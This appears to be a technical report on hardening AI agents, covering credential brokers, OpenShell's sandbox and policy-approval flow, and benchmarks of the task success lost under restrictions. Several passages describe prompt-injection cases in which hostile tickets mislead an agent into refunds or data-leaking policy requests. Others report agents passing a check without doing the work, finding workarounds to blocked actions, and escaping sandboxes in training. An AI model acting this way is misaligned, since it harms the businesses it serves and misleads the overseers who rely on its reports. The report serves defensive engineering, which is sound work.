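The shop's engineers would have little to relearn, since they pass secrets to the pipeline under the same names as before. They also don't have to turn on a secure mode, whereas OpenClaw's owners have to turn on sandboxing themselves. This removes a common reason protection fails: nobody enables it. Some of the protection still depends on the installation, because the read-only file system comes from settings that Harness publishes for running the container, and the firewall rule depends on the runner.

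### Whose permissions the agent uses

The four layers limit what an attacker can take from the container, but not what the agent may ask an approved service to do. In a second post, Harness (2026) acknowledges that even a perfectly sandboxed agent is "still a liability" if it has more access than its task requires.

Harness creates a temporary token for each run on its own platform. The token can carry only permissions that the person who started the run already has, and it usually carries far fewer. Harness deletes the token when the run ends. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem. If the shop's trainee isn't allowed to deploy software, an agent that the trainee starts can't deploy it either.

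Harness also records each call to an outside tool, including the agent, the run, the person, the request details and the result. If several work tickets change at two in the morning, an engineer can look up which run changed them and who started it. These records meet most of the need for a named identity, although the six-agency guide calls for a distinct identity for each agent and Harness's agents use a person's. Using a person's identity works less well when a schedule or a customer's ticket starts the run. The company then has to decide whose permissions the agent should use, and choosing an administrator's would undo much of the benefit.

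The token feature isn't on for everyone either. According to Harness's documentation, customers have to ask support to enable it.

### Misuse of permitted services

The temporary token covers only Harness's own platform. For outside services, Harness gives the example of two agents that share a connection to Jira, a work-tracking system. One agent needs to create tickets and the other only needs to read them, but by default both can also delete them. An administrator can list the actions allowed on the connection, and each agent's author can list the actions that agent needs. A gateway outside the agent then permits only the actions on both lists.

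A hijacked agent can do harm even if it can reach only a short list of approved hosts. Besides issuing the false refund for the sofa, it could copy the shop's private code into a public comment on GitHub, one of those hosts, if its permissions allow it to post there.

GitHub reduces this risk by letting its agents read from GitHub while they work but queuing everything they try to write, such as comments and proposed changes. After an agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether each kind of change is permitted, enforces a limit such as three proposed changes per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. This works well for a pipeline agent, because its changes can wait until the end. It wouldn't work for the shop's operations agent, which has to restart the payment service before it can confirm that checkout works.

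*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a stricter broker that checks the action as well as the destination. A separate system first approves one exact operation and signs a certificate for it. Just before carrying out the operation, the broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has revoked or used the certificate, and that conditions haven't changed. It then creates a short-lived credential for that operation alone. A certificate for a €40 refund on one order would not allow a €400 refund or a second one.

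The shop would need rules for deciding which refunds to approve, and writing those is the hard part. He and Yu's broker also protects a system only if that system rejects changes from any other source. An agent with an old key that still works can bypass the broker.

### A critical broker and a list to maintain

A broker concentrates risk. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) shows that a service that forwards agents' requests to models can read and alter everything it handles in plain text. A company that uses any credential broker has to trust it and update it promptly. Harness limits the damage by running a broker inside each agent's container, so a compromised broker should expose only the keys that the shop passed to that container. However, this puts the broker right next to the program that Harness assumes is hostile.

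The broker can also stop useful work. A wrong setting caused this when Kenney and colleagues tested their vault. The shop's engineers need an alert when that happens, and a way to call the courier themselves.

The allowlist needs regular attention too. According to Harness, whoever defines an agent lists the hosts it may reach, either by exact name or by a pattern that can match many names. An engineer tired of adding the courier's hosts one by one may write a pattern broad enough to include a stranger's site. *Caging the Agents* adds that rules based on numerical network addresses go out of date when a service moves to new ones, and that somebody has to manage the temporary exceptions developers ask for. Harness's list uses names, which should avoid most of the trouble with changing addresses. The shop still has to remove old entries, as ForcedLeak showed.

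## NVIDIA OpenShell and NemoClaw, a policy layer around an existing agent

Harness built its controls into an image for its own pipeline agents, but a company that already runs OpenClaw needs controls it can put around an agent somebody else wrote. In March 2026, NVIDIA released two open-source packages for this purpose, OpenShell and NemoClaw.

OpenShell is the runtime that starts the agent in a sandbox and checks what the agent tries to reach. NVIDIA's *Architecture Details* describes it as a general-purpose platform with "no opinions about what runs inside". NemoClaw is a reference package that makes the choices OpenShell leaves open. It supplies a sandbox image, a starting policy and model settings, and it handles set-up, backups and upgrades. NemoClaw puts OpenClaw itself inside the sandbox, whereas the connector behind two of the Claw Chain flaws left OpenClaw on the host.

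Both packages are young. In August 2026, a copy of OpenShell's introductory file still described it as "Alpha software" for one developer on one machine, but the current documentation covers version 0.1.x, which NVIDIA presents as a runtime for fleets of agents, with a stable release schedule. NemoClaw is at version 0.0.140, and NVIDIA still calls it an early preview in the release notes. It first supported OpenClaw and now also supports Hermes, LangChain's Deep Agents Code and a coding agent called Pi. Without NemoClaw, OpenShell can run other agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

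### What the sandbox restricts

OpenShell relies on three features of the Linux kernel. The first, Landlock, limits which files a program can open. Under the starting policy in NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, a page from an early version of NemoClaw, the agent could write to its work folder and the temporary folder but only read the system folders. The furniture shop's agent could therefore edit a courier script but not open an engineer's login keys in her home folder. According to the page, Landlock applies on a "best-effort basis", which usually means that the agent will still run without it on a machine whose kernel lacks the feature. The shop should therefore check its server before relying on Landlock.

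The second feature, seccomp, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. OpenShell's filter blocks the calls a program would use to take on another user's rights. NVIDIA (2026) adds that OpenShell won't start an agent as administrator.

The third is a network namespace, which gives the sandbox a network separate from the host's. The agent's connections have to go through the supervisor, a program that checks each one against the policy and opens the real connection only if the policy allows it.

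OpenShell fixes the file and system-call rules when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules while the agent works. An engineer therefore has to build a new sandbox to give the shop's agent access to another folder, but she can allow another website in the middle of a task.

### Why the policy sits outside the agent

NVIDIA argues that an agent with full access and built-in guardrails is "a long-running process policing itself". Anyone who takes control of that process also controls its guardrails. Claudie has a similar weakness because the script that blocks its email depends on a settings file on the Mac where Claudie runs.

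OpenShell keeps the policy in its own gateway, a control program unrelated to the OpenClaw gateway that receives messages. NVIDIA compares this to a web browser, which asks the user whether a website may use the camera and enforces the answer, whatever code the website contains.

A hijacked agent could still leak data through any destination it is allowed to reach, for example in its replies to tickets. NVIDIA's security guide for NemoClaw warns of this risk, but the company's blog overstates the protection when it says that an agent cannot "leak credentials or private data, even if compromised".

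### What a network rule can express

A rule in OpenShell can specify the program making a request, the destination, the method (whether the request reads or changes something) and the path, which is the part of the web address after the site's name. The shop could therefore let its agent check a delivery's status but not cancel the delivery, even though the courier offers both through the same service. The supervisor also replaces placeholder credentials with real ones, much as Harness's broker does.

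The program part of a rule doesn't distinguish between scripts run by the same interpreter. NVIDIA says its policy engine lets an agent install a verified skill but not run an unreviewed program. However, the example policy in NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* gives network access to Python and Node, and the kernel identifies any running Python script only as Python. A malicious skill written in Python would therefore get the same access as the agent's own Python scripts.

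Rules can also allow more access than the task needs. The same guide lets Pi reach a GitHub site to read one file, and notes that this opens every public repository on that site. An engineer has to limit the rule to a specific path to prevent this.

### The privacy router

An agent sends its model whatever it is working on, so a shop that uses a hosted model sends its customers' tickets to the model's provider. The privacy router was meant to control this. It was the third main part of the March release, alongside the sandbox and the policy engine. The agent sends its model calls to one address inside the sandbox, and the router forwards them to a model the operator has chosen. If that model runs on the shop's own hardware, the prompts never reach a cloud provider, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox routes all inference to a local model* (2026).

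The launch post promised to send sensitive material to a local model and other work to Claude or GPT where the policy allowed it. But as of May, the settings in NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* were a provider, a model and a time limit. None of them depends on what a prompt contains, so the operator chose one destination for everything on that route. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, the standard set-up in the spring sent the agent's calls to a Nemotron model hosted in NVIDIA's cloud rather than to a local model.

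NVIDIA has since reworked this part. Some newer set-ups still use the shared address, but many attach a model provider directly to the sandbox, and the agent calls the provider itself with a placeholder for the key. The remaining control is mostly an allowlist of model providers. This is useful, but the shop still has to decide which of its agents may send customer data to which provider.

### A destination the policy doesn't list

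Suppose the shop's courier moves its tracking pages to a new web address, and nobody adds it to the policy. When a customer asks where her sofa is, the agent tries the new address.

For this situation, NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional OpenShell feature that lets the agent ask for a narrow change to the network policy.

| Step | What happens | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
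| Denial | OpenShell blocks the request and tells the agent which destination, program, method and path it refused | A denied request |
| Proposal | The agent asks for permission to read pages at the new address | A proposed rule |
| Decision | An engineer approves or rejects the rule from outside the sandbox | An approval or a rejection |
| Update | OpenShell loads the approved rule without restarting the sandbox | A loaded policy |
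| Retry | The agent repeats the request it made at the start | An allowed request |

If the agent asks for access to the courier's whole site, the engineer can reject the proposal with a note that the tracking pages are enough. OpenShell passes the note to the agent, which can then propose a narrower rule. The log records the whole sequence, from the first refusal to the request that succeeded, for whoever reviews the night's work.

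The feature is off by default. Without it, the engineer can still use the approval screen described in NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, which lists each blocked request with its destination and the program that made it. An approval lasts only as long as the sandbox. Recreating the sandbox returns the policy to its starting list, so the engineer has to add the courier's new address to the policy file to keep it.

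This arrangement leaves the agent fairly free to learn. It can write a script or work out a new procedure without asking anyone, as long as it uses only the files and destinations it can already access. Access to any others requires a decision. Some learning also needs preparation. Pi normally downloads two search tools when it first needs them, but OpenShell's policy blocks the download, so in NVIDIA's guide both tools are built into the image beforehand.

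### Approving by habit

The customer still has to wait for an engineer to wake up. In March, NVIDIA wrote that an agent needing constant approval leaves its owner "babysitting" it. Live approval can have the same result if the starting policy is too short.

Automating the easy decisions can reduce the waiting. In May, the OpenShell contributor zredlined (2026) described a code change in which a policy prover, a program that uses formal logic to work out what a policy permits, checks each proposal. Proposals that raise no new findings go through in about a second, while risky ones wait for a person. But according to the Policy Advisor page from the same month, the feature never grants access automatically, so the shop should test what its own version does. NVIDIA now says the prover gives evidence to "human and AI reviewers".

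The prover can establish that a rule stays within the shop's limits, but not that the courier owns the new address. An attacker might write in a ticket that tracking has moved to a site they run, and the agent would then propose a narrow, read-only rule for that site. As with the ticket about the late sofa, a lookup is enough to send other customers' order details to the attacker.

An engineer might catch this, but perhaps not if she has approved thirty harmless requests that week. *NVIDIA OpenShell*, a third-party overview of the software, quotes NVIDIA's AI Red Team as finding that developers "simply approve potentially risky actions without reviewing them" when there are too many requests. The approval screen lets developers approve every pending request at once after a single confirmation. Resetting approvals with each new sandbox removes old mistakes, but the engineer then has to answer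 the same requests again, which adds to her fatigue.

The agent also gives a reason with each proposal, but if a hostile ticket has misled the model, that reason will repeat the ticket's claims. NVIDIA tells reviewers to judge the rule itself and treat the reason only as context. For the shop, that means checking a new address with the courier. Listing every routine destination in the policy file in advance would help keep requests rare enough to read. It would also help to leave unfamiliar destinations blocked until morning.

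### Running it as a service

**Central policy** is among the better developed parts. Policies are text files, so the shop can review changes to them as it does code, and one OpenShell gateway can manage many sandboxes with separate permissions for different teams. An edit to a shared provider profile reaches every sandbox that uses it, including those already running. This is convenient when the courier changes its address, but a careless entry gives all of those agents access to the destination it lists.

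**Logs** record the destination, program and decision for each network request. They stay on the local machine by default, according to NVIDIA's *How do I get a real-time audit log of every network request* (2026). An attacker who took over that machine could delete them, so the shop should copy them elsewhere. OpenShell can export them in a standard format. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a company-wide design that starts with central logging, individual virtual machines and human approval for changes, then adds OpenShell in a second phase. That order is sensible for a team that has none of these yet.

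**Updates** to NemoClaw don't patch agents that are already running, because existing sandboxes keep their old images until someone rebuilds them. Before rebuilding, the engineer has to save any live approvals she wants to keep. NemoClaw's commands also try to send usage data to an NVIDIA test server unless the owner turns this off.

**Recovery** is documented, and NVIDIA has recently done a lot of work to repair it. NemoClaw can back up an agent's state without the credentials, and it can resume some interrupted upgrades. If the backup fails before NemoClaw replaces an OpenClaw sandbox, the old sandbox stays in place. Six of the seven releases from 0.0.134 to 0.0.140 mention recovery in their opening summaries, so users are evidently still finding ways for it to fail. The shop should rehearse a restore before it depends on one. It also needs backups from more than one date, because a backup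 may bring back a hostile note in the agent's memory.

Other parts of NVIDIA's plans are further from use. NVIDIA wrote on its blog that OpenShell "will be integrated" into business software from SAP and ServiceNow, and that it is working with security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike to align their controls. These are only announcements, so companies can't configure them. NVIDIA also promised support for Red Hat's OpenShift in the same post, but its developer guide had a page for that by June. In September, NVIDIA added the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a monitoring system called Sentry and enforcement in its BlueField-4 network hardware. NVIDIA calls this a reference design, so a buyer would still have to assemble it.

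### Airlock's criticism

NVIDIA's case depends on keeping enforcement out of the agent's reach, and OpenShell has increased the separation between the two. In May, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* said that the supervisor "runs inside every sandbox workload", which put it outside the agent's process but in the same sandbox. By version 0.1.2, the supervisor had moved to a separate environment, such as a second container.

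*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, points out that a helper process inside the sandbox still applies the Landlock file rules to the agent. Those rules restrict the agent but not the helper or the other programs around it. As with Harness's layers, an agent that took over the kernel could get past the file rules. If the supervisor's container shares that kernel, the agent could also reach the network rules and the real keys.

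Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in two confidential virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network of its own, so every file access and connection goes through the supervisor's machine, which also holds the keys and sends its logs to an external append-only ledger. The design needs processors with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. None were on sale when the researchers wrote the paper, so they tested it on an emulator and on a development board that imitates the missing features. Across 12 OpenClaw tasks, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the ledger. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

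How much the criticism matters depends on the attacker. A hostile ticket that misleads the model doesn't break the kernel, and OpenShell's existing separation protects against such attacks much better than a prompt or a settings file. The criticism matters more for very capable agents. Abdollahi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of agents that escaped several kinds of sandbox during training. Their design also protects against a malicious host, which a shop that owns its server may not need. Running the agent in an ordinary virtual machine, with the supervisor and the keys outside it, would provide part of the same separation on hardware the shop can already buy, but it would not stop an agent that can break out of virtual machines.

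## What hardening costs in finished work, measured by Boundary-Bench

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured what coding agents lose when they work under security restrictions. The team built Boundary-Bench, an open-source add-on that runs an existing benchmark under such restrictions, and recorded how many tasks the agents finished and what they spent. By contrast, Abdollahi and colleagues timed an agent running under Airlock but didn't check its answers, and Every never estimated what Claudie lost by giving up outbound email.

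The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by entering commands, such as compiling a program, repairing a code repository or setting up a web server. An automatic check decides whether the agent succeeded. The researchers tested twelve models, each with one harness. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four others in Terminus-2. Each model tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 runs.

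### Three levels of restriction

| | Open access | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Any destination | Nearly any destination | 205 listed domains |
| **Files** | The agent can change any file | Only the limits on an ordinary user | The agent can change only its work folder, temporary files and caches |
| **Privileges** | Administrator ("root") | Ordinary user | Ordinary user with no way to regain administrator rights |

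The strict level follows controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, though the researchers don't claim compliance with it. Its list of domains comes mostly from the default list for the web version of Claude Code and covers code hosts, package registries and similar sites. The researchers added no sites for particular tasks. The agent could still read files throughout the system, so this level protects files against tampering but doesn't keep them secret.

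The operating system enforced the limits, and automatic tests confirmed them before each run. Nobody told the agents about them, so an agent learned that a site was blocked when its download failed, and that a folder was read-only when it tried to save something there. Most companies would tell their agents about the limits. The furniture shop could write in its agent's standing instructions where it may install software and which sites it can reach, so the study probably overstates how much finished work the shop would lose under the same restrictions.

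### Every pair lost success and cost more

The study reports what each pair spent on one pass through all 89 tasks. Dividing this by the number of tasks solved gives the cost per solved task, which includes the money spent on failed tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, solved about 64 tasks for $13.28 with open access, or $0.21 each. Under the strict policy it solved about 48 for $15.41, or $0.32 each.

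| Model | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strict | Change in total cost, open to strict | Cost per solved task, open | Cost per solved task, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16.0% | $0.21 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23.0% | $0.35 | $0.54 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +35.8% | $0.36 | $0.67 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34.4% | $0.39 | $0.74 |
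| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +46.9% | $0.39 | $0.75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +30.8% | $0.46 | $0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29.2% | $0.61 | $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167.3% | $0.63 | $1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21.4% | $1.74 | $2.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33.0% | $1.85 | $2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +34.8% | $3.12 | $5.00 |
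| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +18.6% | $4.50 | $6.22 |

Hardening reduced Grok 4.5's success rate the least, by 7.1 points, but raised its total cost by 167.3%. It reduced Claude Sonnet 5's success rate the most, by 18.3 points, and raised its cost by 21.4%. Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, and its cost rose by 16.0%.

With open access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 solved similar numbers of tasks at almost the same price, so a company would have had little reason to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the strict policy they still solved similar numbers, but each solved task cost about twice as much with Grok.

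The cheapest model may not be the best value. Under the strict policy, Sol solved about 18 more tasks than Luna and cost $43 more, or roughly $2.40 for each additional task. A few minutes of the shop engineer's time cost more than that, which matters if she has to finish whatever the agent doesn't.

Results also depend on the harness. When the researchers ran Luna in Grok Build instead of Codex, its success with open access fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. Grok 4.5 also did worse in Codex than in its own harness. A company therefore has to test the combination of model and harness it intends to use. The figures for Claude Fable 5 reflect a mixture of models, because Anthropic's safety system passed 29.9% of Fable 5's requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

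### Most of the loss came from removing root access

Luna's success rate fell to 56.6% when it lost root access, before the researchers further restricted its network or files. That drop accounts for 15.3 of the 18.0 points it lost overall. The other pairs followed a similar pattern. Averaged over all twelve pairs, success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% without root access, then to 59.4% under the strict policy. Four pairs scored slightly higher under the strict policy than at the non-root level, probably by chance.

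Many of the tasks require software that the container doesn't have, and the usual way to install it needs administrator rights. An agent without those rights has to find a way to install the software in its own folder. The results don't prove that network limits have little effect on task completion, because the researchers never tested them alone, and tasks that already fail without administrator rights can't show any further loss when the network is also restricted.

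The shop could probably avoid some of this loss by building the programs its agent needs into the container image, as NVIDIA's guide does for Pi.

### Seven tasks that the policy ruled out

A restricted agent may fail a task because it can't find a permitted solution or because the policy forbids what the task requires. To separate these causes, Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strict policy. Of the 89 solutions, 50 worked unchanged. For another 32 tasks, they wrote new solutions that stayed within the rules. For five of these, they also had to correct the automatic checks, which had looked for a program only in the standard location although the tasks didn't require it to be there.

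The researchers classed the remaining seven tasks as impossible under the policy. Six required the agent to put software or settings in folders that the policy made read-only. The seventh required a file from Hugging Face, a model- and data-sharing site that wasn't on the list of allowed domains. An engineer could have made that task possible by approving the site through a live policy update of the kind OpenShell offers, but the study allowed no exceptions.

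In 13 runs, agents passed the Hugging Face task anyway by submitting the expected number without doing the calculation. They may have seen the answer in training, and the check tested only for the number. The paper's totals imply that Grok 4.5 passed five of its 21 strict runs on the seven tasks. The Hugging Face task can explain at most three of these, so apparently at least one of the other six tasks was possible after all, or its check passed a run it should have failed.

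Grok also spent about $48 of its $123 under the strict policy on these seven tasks, based on the difference between its costs for all 89 tasks and for the 82 solvable ones. With open access, the seven had cost just over a dollar. An agent may keep trying an impossible task until its budget runs out, so the shop should set a spending limit for each task.

On the 82 solvable tasks, average success fell by 7.4 points, from 72.5% to 65.1%. This drop is about half the average loss on the full set, and is a better estimate of how much worse the agents themselves performed.

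The loss on those 82 tasks was also uneven. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and costs rose by 14%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs were 2.59 times as high. The two groups had been about equally difficult with open access. A team can therefore predict much of the loss before it pays for any agent runs by checking which of its known solutions still work under the policy.

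### Timeouts, wrong answers and early stops

The researchers sorted failed runs into three kinds. Timeouts used at least 95% of the time allowed, and early stops were among the shortest tenth of runs on their task. The researchers counted the rest as wrong solutions, apart from a few technical errors.

On the 82 solvable tasks, timeouts rose from 12.0% of runs with open access to 16.4% under the strict policy. Wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%, while early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. So the restrictions rarely made agents give up sooner. More often, they made agents run out of time or finish with a solution that didn't pass.

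For an agent that works overnight, a wrong solution is more troublesome than running out of time. The shop's engineer can see in the morning that a job ran out of time, but a wrong solution may look finished. In one statistics task, agents installed the necessary software in their own folders and calculated correct results. All 36 runs still failed because the task required other programs to be able to use the software, and only the agent's own script could. Similarly, a new report script at the shop could work during the agent's test and then fail when the nightly schedule starts it.

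The kind of failure depended on the pair of model and harness. Models running in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the additional timeouts, while the additional failures in Codex were almost all wrong solutions. A company that chooses Codex would therefore need good automated tests more than longer time limits.

Successful runs also took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens under the strict policy, when the researchers compared runs by the same pair on the same task. They then ran Luna 100 times under each policy on each of two tasks. When compiling a complex program, Luna succeeded 84% of the time under either policy, but the strict policy raised its median cost to 2.9 times the original. When training an image classifier, its success rate fell from 90% to 29% and its median cost tripled. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Almost all of the extra money was spent on finding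 another way to do what the policy had blocked.

### How agents reacted to refusals

Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 runs under the strict policy. In 675 of them, about a third, the system refused at least one action. Most refusals involved the network, and many came from repeated attempts to reach the same place. Agents that met a blocked site averaged 10.5 network refusals, while agents that lacked a privilege averaged 1.4 privilege refusals. Some of the repetition came from installation software, which often retries failed downloads automatically, so a high count doesn't show that the agent itself kept trying.

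Otherwise, agents typically looked for the same material elsewhere or built what they needed from parts they could still get. A company wants them to do this when the alternative is permitted. This behavior is another reason to keep the limits where the agent can't change them.

A third of the runs had refusals with no attacker involved, which complicates David C's suggestion to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. If every refusal set off an alert, the shop's engineers would soon start ignoring the alerts. They would do better to learn which refusals are normal for each job and look into the unusual ones, such as a blocked attempt to reach a site unrelated to deliveries.

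### How far the results apply to an operations agent

Terminal-Bench tasks are short, and each starts in a fresh container. The shop's agent works for months, remembers earlier jobs and mostly repeats the same kinds of work. The study did not measure the effects of this memory. The agent could save a note about where it may install software and avoid the same refusal next time, but it could also save a bad workaround and use it for weeks.

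Three runs per task are too few to rank pairs with similar scores, because some pairs' success rates had a standard deviation of almost five points across the runs. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. Davidovich and colleagues gave each task the same resources at every hardening level, so resource differences can't explain the losses they found, but a company with smaller machines may see different losses.

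The time limits probably increased the measured loss, since timeouts made up about 59% of the additional failures. An agent with all night to finish might have completed some of those tasks. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench has recalibrated time and memory limits and fewer timeouts than version 3.0. Repeating the study on version 4.0 would help show how much of the loss came from the restrictions and how much from the time limits.

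Accomplish AI, the company where the researchers work, paid for the study. It published the code, so others can check the results.

Nobody attacked the agents in Boundary-Bench, so it measures how much the restrictions reduce finished work but not how much protection they provide. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026) measured both for nine security mechanisms in six coding harnesses. Cutting off the network and making files read-only reduced successful attacks but also reduced finished work substantially. Lists of permitted commands reduced attacks with only a small loss of finished work, and lists of forbidden commands even came with a slight gain. Some attacks still succeeded by routes that a mechanism didn't cover, which supports NVIDIA's advice not to rely on command lists alone.

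### What earlier defences cost

Davidovich and colleagues compare their work with two earlier defences, CaMeL and Progent, which control an agent's tool calls instead of its operating system. They say that CaMeL lowered the success rate by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens, and that an agent with Progent could still finish most of its tasks. Both results come from the defences' own developers, and later tests were less favourable.

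CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. A hostile ticket can therefore influence the data the program handles but can't add a step to it.

The agent has to follow a plan made before the relevant information was available. When checkout fails, the shop's agent doesn't know whether to restart the payment service until it has read the logs. The plan can include a restart in case the connections have run out, but the agent can't add a step if it finds an unforeseen problem in the logs.

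In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in finished work in October, using five models on 112 industrial tasks in which a main agent delegated work to four others. CaMeL reduced success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. In a separate security test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. The researchers closed this gap with a separate channel for untrusted data, which reduced success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

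*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is more flexible. A model writes a list of permitted tool calls for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. Ordinary code checks each update, and updates that would give the agent new permissions need approval. On AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent, mainly GPT-4o, finished about as many tasks as before.

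AgentDojo favours such defences, however, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, all of which require this. Without a defence, three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of them. With Progent they completed between 7% and 25%, and with CaMeL they completed none. Progent set permissions poorly when the agent had many tools, and the errors accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful.

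AgentDyn is deliberately hard, and the three models are old. But operations work often resembles it, since an engineer usually decides what to do next based on the first log she opens. A fixed plan would work much better for the shop's nightly stock report than for its outages.

Two other defences had drawbacks that a success rate alone would not show. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a model check each proposed action and send rejected ones back for revision. This used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and after a rejection the agent completed its task at most 21% of the time. They tested only two small open models, and stronger ones might recover more often. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a defence against planted memories in agents like OpenClaw. In one scenario it stopped all 15 attacks and the agent still completed all 15 harmless tasks, but the work cost 1.74 times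 as much and took 2.26 times as long. The shop could accept that delay more easily for a stock report than for repairs to a broken checkout page.

These percentages come from different tasks and models, so they can't show which defence is cheapest overall.

### Testing the shop's own tasks first

The shop can apply the same method on a small scale before it chooses a model. Its engineers could take 20 jobs from the past few months, such as changing a connection limit or updating a courier script, and write down how somebody solved each one.

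They should first repeat those solutions under the planned policy, without an agent. If a solution fails, they can add a program to the image, permit another folder, approve a site or leave that job to a person. This takes only some staff time, and it keeps the agent from spending money on jobs that the policy forbids.

The engineers can then run two or three combinations of model and harness on the remaining jobs, with the instructions the agent will have in production. For each combination, they should record the success rate, the cost per solved job, the time taken and the number of wrong answers that looked finished. They also need the same figures without the policy to tell whether a poor result comes from the restrictions or from the model.

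With three attempts at each of 20 jobs, the shop would have 60 runs. At a true success rate of 70%, chance alone could move the result by about 12 points in either direction, even if the runs were independent. Such a test could show that one agent costs twice as much as another, as Grok did, but it couldn't distinguish two agents whose success rates differ by five points. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the harness or the policy, because the study found that each can change the result.
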